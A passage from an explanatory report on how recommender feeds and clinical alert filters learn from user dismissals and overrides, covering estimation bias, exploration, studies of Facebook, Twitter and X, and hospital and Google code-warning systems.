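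The model helps to separate a change in taste from an estimation error. An acceptance rate of 60% corresponds to an interest of 0.405. If each dismissal lowers interest by 0.01, the largest step in these simulations, three dismissals in a row reduce it to 0.375, and she would still accept 59.3% of A's items. The recommender has already dropped A by then, although her taste has barely changed.

In this model, a person's taste changes only when she sees the item, whereas the hot stove effect lasts because she doesn't see it, so the two problems need different responses. Showing A again corrects a mistaken estimate, but if she has really come to dislike A, it may deepen the dislike. Her dislike could also fade while A is out of sight, but without her reactions the recommender couldn't detect the change.

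Both studies tested their theories on simulated users. Jiang and colleagues also cite an analysis of real behaviour on MovieLens, which found that the films recommended to people and the films they chose became less varied over time. Either a change in taste or an estimation error could produce this pattern. To distinguish them, a recommender would need a reliable acceptance rate from before the demotion and a new one from after it, and it can only measure the new one by showing the source again.

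### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Engineers would prefer to correct the estimate without showing anyone more unwanted items. They usually use propensity weighting, which divides each reaction by the probability that the recommender would show that source. If the recommender showed source A on a random 2% of occasions, each reaction to A would count 50 times.

This removes the bias but makes the estimate very erratic. A would be shown about twice in 100 occasions, and if it were shown exactly twice, its estimated acceptance rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. When Nie and colleagues tried the method in simulations of 8 to 40 rounds, its average squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the uncorrected averages.

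The method also fails if a source has no chance of appearing, because it gets no reactions to reweight. This happens to many sources in a feed that always shows the highest-scoring items.

Nie and colleagues tested two alternatives. The first takes two observations each time, using one to choose sources and the other only to estimate their value. Its estimates are unbiased but use only half of the data, and in the short simulations their squared error was 1% to 35% higher than without any correction. The second calculates which true values best explain the results, given the rule that chose what to observe. It removed at least 82% of the bias in every short test and also reduced the squared error. But engineers must know the rule exactly and add random noise to the choices, so this method can't correct the bias in an existing log. Some of the improvement probably comes from the noise, which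 gives low-ranked sources more exposures.

### Penalties that fade

A simpler remedy is to let the penalty expire. The 2023 rule that cut an author's scores after a dismissal did this, though Twitter's published code shows that the penalty took longer to expire than *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports. After a 14-day filtering period, the multiplier on the author's scores rose from 0.2 to 1 by day 154, so after 70 days it was 0.52 rather than 0.6.

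The same code had another rule for dismissing a whole type of suggestion. It hid that type for 7 days after one dismissal, 14 after two, and so on up to 28. No type could be hidden permanently, so someone who never wanted to see one would have to dismiss it about 13 times a year.

According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, "Show less" lowers the score of a post and similar posts only temporarily. Facebook's predictions also use some signals that cover only a short period, such as the number of times a person has scrolled quickly past a friend's posts in the past seven days. If the friend's posts don't appear for a week, that count returns to zero, though other signals may still keep the posts ranked low.

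When a penalty fades, the source gets another chance without any new evidence in its favour, which is what a wrongly demoted source needs. But the chance may be brief. If the reader pressed the button for every item she dismissed, A would avoid another penalty on its next three items only 21.6% of the time (0.6³). Even after the penalty ends, the ranking model may still predict that she will reject A, because it was trained on the same dismissals.

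The effect of a rejection can also wear off too easily, as it did for some of the cloned TikTok accounts when they resumed watching a rejected topic. Neither Twitter's code nor Meta's page reports how many demoted sources recover. A platform could find out by lifting the penalty early for a random sample of demoted sources and comparing people's reactions with what its model had predicted.

### What exploration costs the reader

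Exploration means showing some items that the system expects to do badly, to learn whether it is wrong. One simple method picks a source at random a fixed share of the time. In Nie and colleagues' simulations with two to five options, picking at random 10% of the time almost eliminated the bias in long runs. This wouldn't help A much in a large feed, because with a million sources and the same 10% rate, the system would pick A at random only about once in every ten million items.

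Exploration on a large platform therefore has to be selective. Sources with low ranks and few exposures are good candidates for it, because the evidence against them is weakest. UCB's bonus favours such sources, and in Nie and colleagues' tests, UCB produced less severe bias than always choosing the option with the highest average.

As a result, the reader sees more unwanted items. If UCB1 showed her 78 items from A among 1,000, she would dismiss about 23 more items than if all 1,000 came from B. Wang, Chen and Lu found that in this family of methods, halving the bias relative to the random error roughly quadruples the number of acceptances lost.

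Most demoted sources probably deserve their low rank, so second chances lead to more dismissals. Suppose a recommender gives ten dropped sources another three-item trial. One is like A, and she would accept only 10% of the items from each of the other nine. She would dismiss about 25 of the 30 items. The source like A would have a 64.8% chance of passing, but there would also be a 23% chance that at least one of the other nine passed by luck. Denrell and March recognised in 2001 that whatever protects good options from hasty rejection also makes people persist longer with bad ones.

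Counting dismissals also treats every unwanted item as equally bad. Another article about blood pressure is a small nuisance, but another betting video could harm someone who is trying to stop gambling. It seems reasonable to try showing a demoted source again after skips and ordinary dismissals, which are ambiguous, but not after blocks or repeated requests to stop showing it.

More exploration could also speed up a change in taste. Jiang and colleagues found that random choices usually slow degeneration, but can accelerate it by helping the recommender discover the items whose appeal grows fastest. They recommend continually adding new items, so that the pool grows at least in proportion to time and the recommender can limit how often it shows any one item.

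Exploration can correct a mistaken estimate of what the reader accepts. But even with unlimited evidence, a recommender that ranks by acceptance would put B, the less accurate source, above A.

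## Correct information that people do not want to see

Favouring source B makes the health items shown to the reader with high blood pressure less accurate. The share of correct items falls from 77.5% when half come from each source to 60% when they all come from B.

Behind this example is a general argument with four steps:

1. People turn away some correct information because it is unwelcome.
2. The recommender can't distinguish these rejections from rejections of bad information.
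3. It therefore demotes the item or its source.
4. As a result, a smaller share of what people see is correct.

Testing the whole argument would require a log of dismissals, a check on whether each dismissed item was correct, and a record of what the feed showed afterwards. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Most of the available evidence is about things similar to dismissals, such as blocks, subscriptions and one company's decision to show less political content.

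### Do people reject correct information?

Psychologists and economists use the term information avoidance for choosing not to learn something that is freely available. For example, some people at risk of an incurable inherited disease decline the test for it. That can be reasonable if the result would cause distress and change nothing. Declining a blood pressure check is harder to defend, because doctors can treat high blood pressure.

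Researchers can observe people rejecting a source on social media. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which ten bot accounts, made to look like ordinary supporters of the Democrats or the Republicans, followed 2,010 politically active Twitter users in December 2020. Users were about 12 times as likely to block a bot that supported the other party as one that supported their own. Most users did not block a bot, however, so the difference was only about 6 percentage points.

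A second experiment, in 2022, added politically neutral bots that reposted news from Reuters, the BBC and similar outlets. People were about four times as likely to block an opposing bot as a neutral one. The neutral bots shared the most reliable news, yet people blocked them about as rarely as bots on their own side, so reliability alone evidently doesn't drive people away.

The reasons people gave for blocking resemble reasons for a dismissal. In two survey experiments, 96 of 1,240 participants chose to block an invented account. The most common reason, given by 27% of them, was that they never wanted to see what it posted. Only 5% blocked it to hide their own posts from it.

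Some of this blocking was probably a reaction to poor content. The Republican bots reposted more toxic material, and from less reliable sources, than the Democratic bots did. In the first experiment, Democrats were 26 times as likely to block a Republican bot as a Democratic one, while Republicans were only about three times as likely to block a Democratic bot as a Republican one. In a survey that showed people profiles without posts, the parties did not differ significantly.

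Quality can't fully explain the blocking, because people in that survey still blocked opposing profiles about three times as often as neutral ones. But Martel and colleagues didn't check whether individual posts were true or test how people treat someone who corrects them. They warn that someone who tries to correct a political opponent's false post may be more likely to get blocked before the correction arrives.

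The first step is only that people reject some correct information because it is unwelcome, which is almost certainly true. How much they reject for this reason is unknown. The 55% given for it in the earlier breakdown of source A's dismissals was an invented figure.

### What a platform can know about a source

A recommender that learns only from behaviour can't distinguish the 22 unwelcome items that the reader dismissed from the two wrong ones, so the second step is correct for such a system. But a platform can also use evidence other than its users' reactions. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) sorted 40 American news organisations into three levels of quality, using ratings that combine the judgements of NewsGuard, Media Bias Fact Check and fact-checking organisations. Facebook has also had its own category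 of high-quality news publishers.

A ranking model with access to such ratings could treat a dismissal as weaker evidence against a source with a good record. But the ratings apply to whole outlets, so they couldn't identify the five wrong items among source A's 100. They also mostly cover news, and people disagree about which outlets deserve a good rating. Still, if a platform can't tell whether a well-known publisher is unreliable or just unwelcome, it has usually chosen not to check. It may have no way to check a small account that nobody has rated. Some fields, such as medicine, offer better checks on whether a rejected message was correct.

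### Levy's Facebook experiment

The audits of TikTok and YouTube found that feeds at least partly demote what people reject, but they didn't distinguish correct items from wrong ones. The closest evidence on unwelcome information comes from an experiment that the economist Ro'ee Levy describes in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021).

In early 2018, Levy recruited about 37,500 American Facebook users. He randomly offered them subscriptions to four liberal news outlets, four conservative outlets, or, in the control group, none. Participants did not have to read anything, and Facebook's algorithm selected which of the outlets' posts to show them, as usual. A browser extension recorded the feeds of a smaller group who agreed to install it.

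When the outlets matched their own politics, 59% of people subscribed to at least one, compared with 48% when the outlets were from the other side. Many in the second group then visited the outlets' websites. People are therefore much more willing to accept opposing news than a strong version of the first step implies.

Even so, people offered opposing outlets saw far fewer posts from them than people offered like-minded outlets did. To find out why, Levy broke each person's exposure to an outlet into three parts:

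exposure = subscribed (1 or 0) × outlet's share of the feed × total posts seen

The middle part measures the algorithm's influence. Suppose an opposing outlet supplies 1% of its subscribers' feeds and a like-minded outlet supplies 1.5%. A subscriber who sees 1,000 posts gets 10 from the first outlet or 15 from the second, and the algorithm accounts for the difference of five. Levy made the same kind of calculation for the choice to subscribe and for time spent on Facebook.

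The algorithm was the largest cause of the gap, accounting for about 40% of it according to Levy's 2024 slides, which cover 1,059 participants. People also subscribed to fewer opposing outlets, and weak evidence suggests they used Facebook less when offered them. If that effect is real, a platform that wants to keep people's attention has a reason to show them less opposing news even if they never dismiss any.

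Facebook's algorithm predicted what would interest each person, probably from her past behaviour, her friends and the other pages she followed. The outlets it predicted would interest her less tended to be those that opposed her views. Levy doesn't claim that Facebook filtered posts by their politics, and he found no sign that the algorithm selected the more agreeable posts *within* an outlet. The whole outlet therefore lost exposure, as we would expect from the third step.

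However, the experiment didn't isolate dismissals, so a lack of clicks could have produced the same result. Opposing news is also only a stand-in for unwelcome correct information. The outlets included MSNBC and Fox News, and nobody checked their posts for accuracy.

### When people argue with what they dislike

Ranking can also promote unwelcome content. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024. A language model labelled each post with the values it expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes tradition and caring. The researchers compared these labels with the values users said they held.

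X users tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts X promoted from those accounts tended to express values slightly opposed to the users' own, with a correlation of −0.15. A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a very small positive one for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the match was much weaker for replies, and slightly negative for Democrats' replies. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with posts she hates could get more of them. The researchers haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

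If they are right, the third step applies mainly to things people reject quietly. An insult to a reader's party might provoke her into replying, which could help the post. She would probably just close an article about salt and blood pressure, and the recommender would count that against the article. The argument may therefore apply better to dull or worrying facts than to political quarrels, although nearly all of the research is about politics.

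### When obeying dismissals makes a feed less accurate

People also dismiss false information. If they dismiss false items more often than correct ones, a recommender that acts on these dismissals will make their feeds more accurate. The fourth step will then fail even if the first three are true.

In the two-source example, suppose the reader dismisses the same share of B's correct and wrong items, as she does with A's. Across 100 items from each source:

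| | Items | Dismissed | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 155 | 44 | 28% |
| Wrong | 45 | 6 | 13% |

Within each source, the user dismisses correct and incorrect items at the same rate. She still dismisses correct items more often overall, because she dismisses a larger share of items from the more accurate source.

Even if she were better at spotting errors, source A might not rank above B. If she dismissed all 40 of B's wrong items and accepted all 60 of its correct ones, she would accept 60% of B's items, the same rate as for A.

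The fourth step therefore depends on whether reliable sources are less welcome than unreliable ones in real feeds, and the evidence is mixed. In Talaga and colleagues' data, Facebook posts from low-quality news outlets averaged 2,924 reactions, compared with 915 for high-quality outlets. However, a few large outlets dominate those averages, and a reaction isn't always approval.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that showed Facebook users less content from sources that shared their politics. This also reduced how much they saw from sources that repeatedly post misinformation, which suggests that some of the material people find agreeable is unreliable. The Twitter users who met the bots, especially Democrats, more often blocked accounts that shared lower-quality material. Martel and colleagues note that such blocking could improve the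 news people see.

### What happened when Facebook reduced politics

Facebook has tried something similar to the fourth step on a large scale. In February 2021 it announced tests that would show people less political content. That August, it said it would give less weight to some engagement signals in response to complaints about too much politics in the feed, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Decides to Curtail Political Content in News Feed* (2021). It also said it would give more weight to how likely people were to give negative feedback on posts about politics and current events. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Facebook later began demoting "sensitive" topics more harshly.

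In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal described internal Facebook research on the effects of demotion. Views of what Facebook considered "high quality news publishers", such as Fox News and CNN, fell more than views of outlets that users considered less trustworthy, and complaints about misinformation rose, according to a passage that Election Law Blog quotes. Engagement didn't increase, according to Social Media Today's account of the same report. An internal analysis concluded that heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost".

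These results match what the fourth step predicts. But they became public through a newspaper's account of internal documents, and the published accounts don't give the size of the difference. Complaints about misinformation can also rise for reasons unrelated to how much of it people see.

The study by Talaga and colleagues suggests the opposite. It covers 5.2 million Facebook posts by the 40 news organisations between January 2016 and February 2025, along with posts by 21 pages unrelated to news, such as Walmart's and the NFL's. Between 2021 and 2024, the average number of reactions to a news post fell by about 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose by about the same percentage. News organisations hadn't started posting less, and traffic to their websites hadn't fallen in parallel, so Facebook's changes are the most likely cause.

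Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions. They had received far more than the others around the 2020 election, but during the reduction outlets at all three quality levels fell to similar numbers. After Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions recovered only for the low- and medium-quality outlets. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new ranking favoured these outlets or whether the start of Donald Trump's second term had raised interest in them.

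The two accounts can both be right. The internal research measured views, while Talaga and colleagues had to use reactions as a substitute. The Journal's findings may also describe the harsher demotion, which could have affected outlets differently from the policy as a whole. Finally, Talaga and colleagues defined quality by outside ratings, whereas the internal comparison partly reflected which outlets users trusted.

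This evidence doesn't show whether the news that remained on Facebook was more or less accurate. There was clearly much less of it, though, and the four-step argument leaves out that kind of loss. If a platform cut items from sources A and B by 78% each, 77.5% of the reader's health items would still be correct. But for every 100 items she used to see, she would now see 22, of which about 17 would be correct. *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models* argues that the bigger problem is that most people see hardly any news, which makes up only 1.4% of Facebook's feed.

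Facebook's reduction is also an imperfect substitute for evidence about dismissals. The company chose to demote political posts for everyone, including people who had never rejected one. An individual's dismissals might affect reliable outlets quite differently.

### Does the loss matter?

Even if all four steps are true, the loss may be harmless, because unwelcome information isn't necessarily important. Someone with high blood pressure who has already changed her diet and takes her tablets may gain nothing from a tenth article about strokes. The fourth step counts every correct item equally, so it can show that a feed has become less accurate, but not that the reader has lost anything she needed. That would require a measure of how useful each item was to her, which a recommender doesn't have.

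Another objection is that exposure may not inform anyone. Two months after his intervention, Levy found no strong effect on what participants knew, and the slant of the outlets had no detectable effect on their political opinions. Seeing opposing news did make people slightly less hostile to the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between their feelings about the two parties was about 0.6 points smaller for those offered opposing outlets than for those offered like-minded ones. Even that result may depend on the setting, as *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites a Twitter experiment in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

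This is a good reason not to expect much from items that people dismiss unread. But a feed that drops source A also changes what the reader accepts. The next table assumes, as before, that she dismisses the same share of each source's correct and wrong items:

| Feed of 100 items | Correct items she accepts | Wrong items she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Half from A, half from B | 55.5 | 19.5 |
| All from B | 54 | 36 |

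She accepts about as many correct items as before, but nearly twice as many wrong ones. Most of the harm comes from the wrong items that replace A, so most of it would remain even if she would have learned nothing from the dismissed items.

People are also entitled to refuse content without giving a reason, as when an adult doesn't want to read about her blood pressure tonight. This objection doesn't dispute any of the four steps, but it challenges the idea that a platform should do something about them. Meta defended its reduction of politics on these grounds, telling Fast Company Middle East that it had acted on "what people told us they wanted".

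But her right to refuse an item doesn't determine what the system should do next. She closed 40 items, but she didn't ask for source A to disappear or for a less accurate source to replace it. Her dismissals can also affect the feeds of people with similar histories, who have refused nothing. Facebook's policy had this problem on a larger scale, because it reduced political content for everyone. Axios' *Facebook tries to end its love-hate affair with politics* (2021) suggested letting each person choose how much they see instead. That would respect refusals much better, provided the control affected only the person who used it.

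### Ranking by what people say they want

If behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, a platform could ask them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how asking would change a feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it, without knowing which set it came from.

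In the preprint by Milli and colleagues, 62% of the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Participants wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the ranked ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

News agencies also appeared far less often in the engagement-based feeds. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the engagement-based ones. Milli and colleagues think this is because news outlets post often, which gives them an advantage in any feed that shows the latest tweets. The drop isn't evidence that people had rejected Reuters.

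The researchers then simulated a third feed. They gave each of a person's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if she wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those chosen by Twitter's ranking.

But the reduction in partisan tweets came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that people deliberately chose might therefore shield them from opposing views even more than one based on engagement. This suggests that people's rejection of political opponents isn't just an impulse they would correct on reflection.

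Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side made the feed much less hostile, without showing people more from their own side. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, so the tie-breaking rule has a large influence.

The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and engagement-based ranking had selected half of them. A real platform could perhaps find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. About 77% of the participants leaned left. Each feed was a snapshot, so the study can't show how authors or readers would adapt. It also didn't measure accuracy.

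The two health sources give an idea of what the method could do for accuracy. Suppose the reader says she wants everything she accepts, and also the 16 items from A that she dismissed because they were badly timed or already known to her. She still refuses the rest. A recommender that knows these answers has 100 items from each source and room for 50:

| How the recommender fills the 50 places | Share from A | Share correct |
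|---|---|---|
| Items she would accept, ties at random | 40% | 74% |
| Items she says she wants, ties at random | 46% | 77% |
| Items she says she wants, ties to the more reliable source | 100% | 96% |

Asking the user makes little difference by itself. The large improvement comes from the rule for ties, which needs evidence about reliability that her own feedback can't provide. The improvement also depends on her wanting more items than the feed has room for, which is common in a large collection.

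Few people fill in surveys, so real platforms would have to predict most of the answers. Many already do this to some extent, according to a workshop of experts from seven platforms that Milli and colleagues cite, and using the answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. Platforms still rank mainly by engagement, partly because they have much more data on it and partly because advertisers pay for people's time.

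Under all three rules, the reader never sees the 22 correct items that she dismissed as unwelcome. Her dismissals no longer make source A lose its place in the ranking, but if one of those 22 items would have prompted her to see a doctor, she still misses it.

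## Medical alerts and software warnings, where correctness can be checked

Hospitals sometimes review the warnings their doctors dismissed to find out which were correct. Hardly anyone does this for items dismissed from a news feed. When a doctor orders a drug, software compares the order with the patient's record and may show an alert, for example that the patient is allergic to the drug or that the dose is too high for her kidneys. The doctor can change the order, or override the alert and go ahead anyway. An override is much like a dismissal, except that a pharmacist can read the patient's record afterwards and judge whether the doctor was right.

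Programmers get similar warnings about their code, and other engineers can check whether the fault is real.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies from settings including intensive care units, children's hospitals and outpatient clinics. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors compared overrides with written criteria and the patients' records. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

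| Subject of the alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

The ranges in the table come from the review's list of individual studies, which differs in places from its summary.

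Some of the variation depends on whose overrides the reviewers read. The 29.4% comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, in which reviewers read 300 overrides of kidney alerts, 200 of them by the clinicians who overrode most often. But frequent overriding isn't always careless. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides of interaction alerts appropriate, though all were by the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates.

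An override can be appropriate even when the alert is correct. The most common reasons clinicians gave were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The risk can be real in both cases, but the clinician already knows about it and has decided to accept it.

Inappropriate overrides are more dangerous than appropriate ones. One intensive care study in the review found 16.5 definite or possible drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The other four studies that looked for injuries also found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

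Checking is slow, so it covers only a tiny share of alerts. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million software-generated alerts, and reviewers assessed 307, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

### What a log of overrides leaves out

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined both the alerts and the doctors' responses at an emergency department in Seoul. The alerts were lines of text that a doctor could ignore without clicking anything. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the records behind 382 of the alerts. They counted an alert as correct if it suited the patient's condition and helped the doctor with the order.

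| | Heeded | Overridden | Reviewers undecided about the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Incorrect alert | 8 | 340 | 6 | 354 |

The doctors were right to override 340 of the 355 alerts that they overrode. A model that learned to predict their overrides would therefore learn something sensible. But suppose it predicted them perfectly and the hospital suppressed every alert that a doctor would override. Leaving out the six undecided cases, the results would be:

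| What the software shows | Alerts shown | Correct alerts shown | Correct alerts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 376 | 28 | 0 |
| Only alerts that doctors would heed | 21 | 13 | 15 |
| Only correct alerts | 28 | 28 | 0 |

In the middle row, the software would discard more than half of the correct alerts, even as the share of alerts that were correct rose from 7% to 62%. The hospital's log would not show this loss because it records only the doctors' responses. The change would look like a success in the log, since doctors would see 94% fewer alerts and heed every one that remained.

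The log in Seoul didn't record overrides reliably. It listed 200 of the alerts as overridden and 182 as not overridden, and 14 alerts in each group were correct, so an override in the log was almost no evidence about whether an alert was correct. When the reviewers read the patients' records, they found that many doctors had deleted an order after an alert and then placed the same order again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as not overridden had really been overridden. After this correction, 62% of the alerts that doctors heeded were correct, compared with 4% of those they overrode. The doctors' decisions were therefore highly informative about whether an alert was correct, but a model trained on the raw log would have missed this.

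These figures probably make alerts look worse than they usually are, because the researchers chose 20 kinds that doctors often overrode. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about which alerts were correct, and less about the responses. An alert counted as correct only if it helped the doctor, so the ones doctors heeded may have been more likely to qualify.

### Do fewer alerts make doctors notice the important ones?

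Hospitals have a good reason to suppress alerts. In the two Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. A clinician who tries to consider more than three warnings carefully for each drug may have less attention left for the ones that matter.

Researchers call this problem alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of it as a doctor responding less to a type of alert after seeing it repeatedly. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* contrasts this explanation with cognitive overload, in which people have too much information and too little time. Removing repeated alerts should help if repetition is the cause, but if the cause is overload, removing other alerts may help about as much.

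Much of the evidence for alert fatigue is correlational. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who received fewer than 10. Busier wards could explain both the larger number of alerts and the difference in what nurses reported.

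*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports better evidence from a randomised trial in intensive care. The hospitals showed only the drug interaction alerts that were clinically relevant in intensive care, and doctors then gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the improvement may come from introducing alerts rather than reducing their number.

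The trial supports choosing alerts by their relevance, not by how often doctors override them. If alert fatigue makes doctors miss important alerts, those alerts are among the ones they override, and a filter trained on overrides will tend to remove them. In Seoul, a filter that predicted overrides perfectly would have hidden 15 correct alerts and left 13, so doctors could not have heeded more than 13 however attentive they became. A cautious filter could still help if it removed only the alerts that doctors almost never heed, provided that few of these were correct.

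A high acceptance rate can also hide the errors a system misses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that MedGuard, which uses machine learning to check prescriptions, raised alerts on only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and that doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. That rate is far higher than usual, but it doesn't measure how many errors MedGuard missed.

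An Israeli hospital's results with a similar product, MedAware, illustrate the problem. The first three columns below are from the review by Graafsma and colleagues, and the last two follow from them:

| System | Alerts per 1,000 prescriptions | Clinically relevant | Changed what doctors did | Relevant alerts per 1,000 prescriptions | Changes per 1,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rule-based alerts | 371 | 16% | 5.3% | 59 | 20 |
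| MedAware | 4 | 85% | 43% | 3 | 2 |

MedAware's alerts were much more likely to be relevant, but the older system produced many more relevant alerts in total. MedAware was used in addition to ordinary alerts, and it may have found errors that they couldn't. Replacing them with MedAware would have eliminated most of the changes that alerts were prompting.

### Models that predict what doctors will ignore

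*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter for a New York hospital system's reminders about the shingles vaccine. The data covered 695,311 reminders to 780 clinicians, who responded in only 16% of patient visits. A model used details of the clinicians, their earlier responses and the patients to estimate how likely a clinician was to respond to a reminder or order the vaccine. The software suppressed reminders with low estimates, using a threshold meant to remove half of all reminders, but it never suppressed one at a patient's first primary care visit.

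In a simulation, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 reminders with the lowest scores. The researchers then switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. It suppressed reminders for 43.7% of appointments. Clinicians ordered an average of 326.3 vaccines a week with the filter on and 331.3 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is a good result for the clinicians, who were interrupted much less and lost few orders. But the researchers couldn't measure what clinicians would have done with the suppressed reminders. With only three weeks in each condition, the pilot could also have missed a 10% fall in orders. Orders did not rise, so there is no sign that clinicians paid more attention to the remaining reminders.

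The model relied most heavily on each clinician's own past responses, which ranged from never responding to responding 92% of the time. It therefore tended to remove reminders for the clinicians who ignored them. But a patient's need for a vaccine doesn't depend on her doctor's habits, and patients whose doctors ignore reminders may be the least likely to get the vaccine without a reminder.

The filter also risks the hot stove effect because it retrained daily on the latest responses. During the pilot, the weeks without the filter supplied fresh evidence, but a permanent filter would need some exploration.

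Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies that used artificial intelligence to improve hospital drug alerts. The largest set of responses came from an American hospital, where researchers trained models on 3.5 million alerts shown to 8,270 clinicians and other users. The best model could filter out 54% of all alerts while keeping at least 99% of those that users would act on.

That 99% covers only the alerts that users already accept. The perfect filter in Seoul would have kept 100% of those alerts, even though it discarded 15 of the 28 correct ones.

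Researchers can count harmful omissions by comparing a model with something other than the doctors' responses. A French system in the same review looked for prescriptions that needed a pharmacist's intervention. It missed 26% of them, none of them life-threatening, while ordinary alert software missed 31%. A hospital can use those figures to decide whether the system is acceptable, but it has no such figures for a filter that researchers have tested only against overrides.

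Doctors' responses also depend on how the software presents a warning. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital study from August 2026, found that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1%. The three levels covered different problems, so presentation can't explain the whole gap. But a model trained on these responses might rate a problem as unimportant because the hospital had given it only a reminder.

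*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that learning from users' responses to alerts may perpetuate poor clinical decisions, so it uses the patient's history instead. If a patient has already taken a drug without a reaction, that is a reason to suppress the allergy alert. This addresses only one cause of overrides, but the evidence does not depend on the doctor's patience with alerts.

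There is good evidence that clinicians reject many alerts for good reasons, and fairly good evidence that removing clinically irrelevant ones helps patients. The case for removing whatever clinicians are likely to ignore is much weaker. The July 2026 review describes such filters as feasible at single sites. Graafsma and colleagues reviewed ten systems and found that hospitals had put only two into practice, and that nobody had tested any of the ten on data from another hospital. The studies of filters trained on responses didn't count the correct alerts that clinicians would have wrongly overridden, so nobody knows whether reducing fatigue makes up for losing those alerts.

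### Google's "Not useful" button

Google has used dismissals to improve warnings as well as to remove them. Its Tricorder platform uses programs called analysers to look for faults in code without running it. Their warnings appear while another engineer reviews the code. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues described the platform in *Tricorder* (2015).

The reviewer can press "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with a warning, and the author can press "Apply fix" to accept a suggested correction. Either can press "Not useful". Google then calculates a rate for each analyser:

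not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

In 2015, Google put an analyser on probation if its "Not useful" rate reached 10%, and might switch it off above 25%. By 2018, Google disabled an analyser above 10% until its authors improved it, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. On a typical day at that time, engineers pressed "Not useful" about 250 times, "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and "Apply fix" about 3,000 times, an overall "Not useful" rate of about 3%.

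The limit is based on effective false positives, which are warnings that a developer sees and chooses not to act on. These include true warnings that the developer misunderstands and ignores, but not false warnings that still lead the developer to make the change. Google gives the example of a warning that a programmer has probably used the wrong command to search a table. Even if she used the right one, she may accept the suggested change because it makes the code clearer.

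By design, the definition does not distinguish between the two rows of the Seoul table, because it is meant to protect developers' trust. Google once showed warnings from an older tool, FindBugs, during code review, but developers lost confidence in it because of effective false positives. Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers and also found that false positives and poor presentation discouraged people from using such tools.

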